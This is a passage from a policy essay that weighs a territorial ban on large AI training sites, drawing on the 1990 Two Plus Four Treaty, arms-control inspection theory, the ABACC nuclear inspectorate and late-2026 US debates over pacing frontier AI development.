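Germany gained unity and kept its place in NATO. Moscow gained money and a limit on NATO's forces in the east. On the night before the signing, as Weston put it, the Soviet side already had "12 billion DM in their kitty". This was a German contribution, mostly towards the cost of maintaining the Soviet army until it left Germany, moving it home and housing it there. It was worth nearly $8 billion then, or very roughly $19 billion at today's prices. Weston saw the money as a reason to concede nothing more.

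NATO gave up very little by accepting the nuclear ban. Weston's letter describes a long argument about allied troops but mentions no one asking for the right to put nuclear weapons in the east. Support for the short-range weapons that might have gone there was already fading. In July 1990 NATO's leaders offered to remove all their nuclear artillery shells from Europe if the Soviet Union did the same.

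For a few years each side also had leverage over the other, because Moscow had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Germany and the German government was paying Moscow in instalments. Both forms of leverage ended in 1994, just as the permanent ban took effect, and Russia has had no comparable way to punish a breach since then.

### What a host would give up with AI

The German payment would buy about half a gigawatt of computing equipment today, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Much of that sum would go to foreign chip makers, so a host that turned away a site of that size would lose only part of it. A finished data centre also employs few people, and local companies could still rent chips abroad. The lasting losses would be tax revenue, investment in the electricity grid and legal control over the machines.

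The military loss is harder to make up for. An army that relies on AI will want chips that no foreign supplier can switch off, and it will not want to send secret data abroad. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (2024), Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They doubt that better verification technology alone would solve this problem for advanced AI. They think a non-proliferation regime has the strongest precedent, but that it is too early to say whether such a regime, verified limits or an international monopoly would be most feasible.

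A territorial ban partly avoids their objection because it leaves development lawful elsewhere. If the ban covered only eastern Germany, the German army could keep its chips in Bavaria, much as NATO could keep its bombs in the Rhineland. A small state whose whole territory fell under the ban would have no such alternative. It might demand guaranteed access to computing abroad, and Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure. With AI, the states that want the ban would more likely compensate the host, whereas in 1990 the host paid the country that wanted the ban.

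### Why inspections can make a deal harder

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often be better off agreeing to limits, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating only partly explains this, because a state could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere. The difficulty is that the inspectors would also see things that would help their own side in a war.

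A deal therefore has to meet two requirements. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Leaving out the discount on future gains, their condition for deterring secret cheating is

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the two sides' combined savings from the deal, *G* is how much more a side gains by cheating successfully than by being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying.

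The faster cheating can succeed, the closer monitoring must be. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 1 for *k*, monitoring must have at least a 22 per cent chance of exposing a secret effort if that effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success doubles to 20 per cent, the required chance of exposure rises to 63 per cent.

Sometimes a state can monitor compliance with its own satellites and spies, without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman do not discuss Article 5, but it fits this pattern, mainly because *G* was so small.

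They test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in shipyards that spies could watch. They did not limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military models and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed such inspections for fear that they would reveal how low its military stocks had fallen, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

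Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and kept them away from the office that both hid weapons work and protected him. He had good reason to fear the inspectors, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier teams while trying to overthrow him. Washington took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

The 1987 missile treaty shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them at its own sites. It and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to narrower inspections. For one Soviet factory, the United States also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

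The arms races in these periods account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending better inspection methods could have prevented. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, as does Vaynman in a 2026 book. She argues that a change of leadership or social unrest can make rivals more willing to agree, sometimes with light monitoring and sometimes with intensive checks. The upheaval of 1990 seems to fit that argument too.

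### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

An inspector who copies an AI model's weights has the model itself, whereas an inspector at a missile base may learn how a missile works but can't leave with one. Careless inspections could therefore spread the capability that a ban is supposed to contain. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

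Besides the weights, inspectors might see other secrets, such as customers' data, the software that makes training efficient, or weaknesses in the site's security. A rival company would pay well for the training software. A hostile government could use the security weaknesses to steal the weights later or sabotage the building.

A broader ban can be easier to check. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which governments could have adopted between the world wars. Compliance would have been easy to see, but the economic cost would have been enormous. An AI host faces a milder version of this choice. If it wants to keep large clusters for inference, it has to give inspectors closer access.

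Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at sites owned by civilian firms and in countries where a free press already reveals a good deal. That is encouraging for AI, since most large data centres in Europe would meet both conditions, though some also do government work.

They also suggest using a third party that reports only whether the host is complying. This works only if both sides believe the third party is impartial and that no intelligence service has infiltrated it. A device that gives only a yes or no answer, like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, would require less trust.

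### Three ways to handle a complaint

Suppose Poland suspects a company of hiding 1,000 AI chips in a warehouse near Berlin. If the German government does not know about the chips, the case is fairly simple, because Germany can enforce its own law. The choice of institution to handle the complaint matters much more if the government denies the report or is protecting the company.

Under rules copied from 1990, no standing body would rule on a breach. Poland would ask Germany for an explanation, and Germany would have no deadline for replying. Each government would judge the evidence for itself, but Germany would have the final say on what "deploy" means. Russia's complaint about the Rostock headquarters is still unresolved after two years. Poland could publish satellite images or ask friendly governments to stop selling chips to Germany. Stopping chip sales is a stronger penalty than anything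 Russia can now impose under Article 5, but it requires the supplier countries to agree with Poland.

Argentina and Brazil ran secret nuclear programmes under military rule and long refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After civilian governments took over, their presidents began visiting each other's nuclear sites in 1987. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and created a joint agency, ABACC, to verify compliance. Inspectors from each country visit the other's sites.

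A commission with two members from each country supervises ABACC, so neither side can outvote the other. The governments settle disputes through diplomacy. If one seriously breaks the agreement, the other may suspend or end it and must inform the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a separate agreement and can report a violation to the UN Security Council, so the system does not depend entirely on good relations between the two countries.

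Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende offers a precedent for inspections that protect trade secrets. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels, and the IAEA objected. Brazil and the agency agreed that inspectors could see the pipes and connections around the centrifuges but not the centrifuges. Inspectors at a data centre could similarly check cables and power supplies without opening the servers or reading any files.

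ABACC works partly because Brazil and Argentina each have nuclear facilities for the other to inspect. Article 5 of the Two Plus Four Treaty restricts only German territory, so Germany would have nothing to inspect in return. States would more easily accept a territorial limit on AI if both sides had a zone, such as eastern Germany and the Russian territory of Kaliningrad.

**An international inspectorate.** The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It would create a new agency with a 15-member council. The five permanent members of the Security Council would have seats but no veto. A complaint would go through these steps:

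1. The accused government acknowledges the complaint within 36 hours and explains itself within five days.
2. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a majority of the council can order an inspection. The complaining state may also ask for one at once.
3. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.
4. If the council finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the host give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

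In a full day, someone could copy a one-terabyte model about ten times over an ordinary fast connection. Searching vehicles would make 1,000 chips hard to remove, but it would not prevent the copying. The draft also limits such inspections to 20 a year in each country and requires both the host and the complaining state to approve the inspectors. Getting that approval could cause further delay unless the two states had approved a list in advance.

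As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage and military strikes to stop the development of superintelligence, even if no attack has occurred. That goes well beyond the usual reading of self-defence in the UN Charter. Such force would be absurd as a penalty under a territorial ban, since the same training might be lawful just outside the zone.

In Scher and colleagues' version, only the United States and China would make decisions at first. This reflects the two countries' leading role in AI, but a complaint by one against the other could easily end in deadlock. The proposed agreement therefore supports each country's own efforts to check on the other.

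| Arrangement | Who decides on a complaint | How fast | What follows a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing body, as in 1990 | Each government for itself; the host on "deploy" | No deadline | Protest, or refusal to sell chips |
| Mutual inspection, as in ABACC | Both governments together | No fixed deadline for settling a dispute | Suspension or end of the agreement, notice to the UN |
| Inspectorate in If Anyone Builds It | Majority of a 15-member council | Five days for an explanation; access within 24 hours of an order | Closer monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force as a last resort |

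Mutual inspection, with an outside body as a fallback, seems the best fit for a zone in one European country. It is faster and more informative than diplomatic protest, and a group of neighbouring countries could set it up without waiting for the United States and China.

None of these arrangements can make governments act on a finding. NIPP, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process (NIPP, 2026). The history of the 1987 missile treaty partly supports this. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of breaking the treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019.

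### How much warning there would be

An AI chip ban can be broken quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten calculated a figure of 100 H100-equivalents per shipping container, so ten lorries could bring 1,000 from Poland in an afternoon. If an existing building had enough spare power and cooling, technicians might have them running within a week. The preparation times below are rough estimates, and the training times again assume 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second per chip.

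| Breach | Preparation | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP once running |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s brought into an existing building | About a week | 29 days |
| 10,000 H100s in a new data centre | Months or years | 3 days |
| 100,000 H100s at a site declared for inference | Hours | 7 hours |

The inspectors' margin is the training time minus the time they need to notice and respond. Under the draft treaty, the response might take seven days: five for an explanation, one for a vote and one for access. If meter readings revealed the 1,000 chips after a day, inspectors would arrive 21 days before training finished. If the electricity company read the meters only once a month, they could arrive eight days after it finished.

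The declared inference site is the most dangerous of the three because, unlike a new data centre, it gives almost no warning. Even inspectors who learned of the breach immediately could not arrive before the training ended, and no complaints procedure could work in seven hours. A host that wants to keep such a site would therefore need physical limits on the links between chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem on a global scale. If the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild the ones it needed. They would still let existing chips run, because they think strong verification and the will to enforce it would be enough. A violator in a single zone would need much less time, because it can buy existing chips from elsewhere.

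A ban can still be useful even if a breach would come with little warning. Moscow accepted Article 5 even though an aircraft could carry a bomb from western Germany to an eastern airfield in about an hour. An AI company that can lawfully train a model in Poland has little reason to do it secretly in Berlin. The more likely violators are companies or governments that foreign data centre operators refuse to serve, and monitoring should concentrate on them.

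### The politics in late 2026

The main American proposals this year have been about the pace of AI development, not about keeping it out of particular places. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not specify when anyone should use those tools to slow it down.

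In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. The evaluators would check safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals.

In November, Amodei made such evaluators one of five principles for a law, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Under the plan, developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one, and the government could block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios column. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states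 would build advanced AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls on chips.

Evaluators inside companies resemble the third party that Coe and Vaynman describe. Unlike inspectors confined to one territory, they could follow a company's work wherever its chips were. But an American evaluator in an American company would reassure the American public more than it would reassure the Chinese government, which would have no say in choosing the evaluator and no right to see the evidence.

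David Sacks, a White House adviser, opposes the plan as "regulatory capture", in which large firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Bolt (2026) reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that he had asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. One answer, given in the staff letter, is that any company that slows down alone loses out to its competitors. Amodei adds that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

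Some supporters of regulation share the worry about self-interest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes rules that change companies' incentives but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. This is a good reason to have someone other than the companies choose the evaluators, but not a reason to do without evaluators.

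The Trump administration has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September it announced an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Two months later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

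Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for their agreement. They propose starting with measures that build confidence and make each side's work more visible. The White House took one small step in September, when it agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Argentina and Brazil also began modestly, and took four years to get from the first presidential visit to a joint inspectorate.
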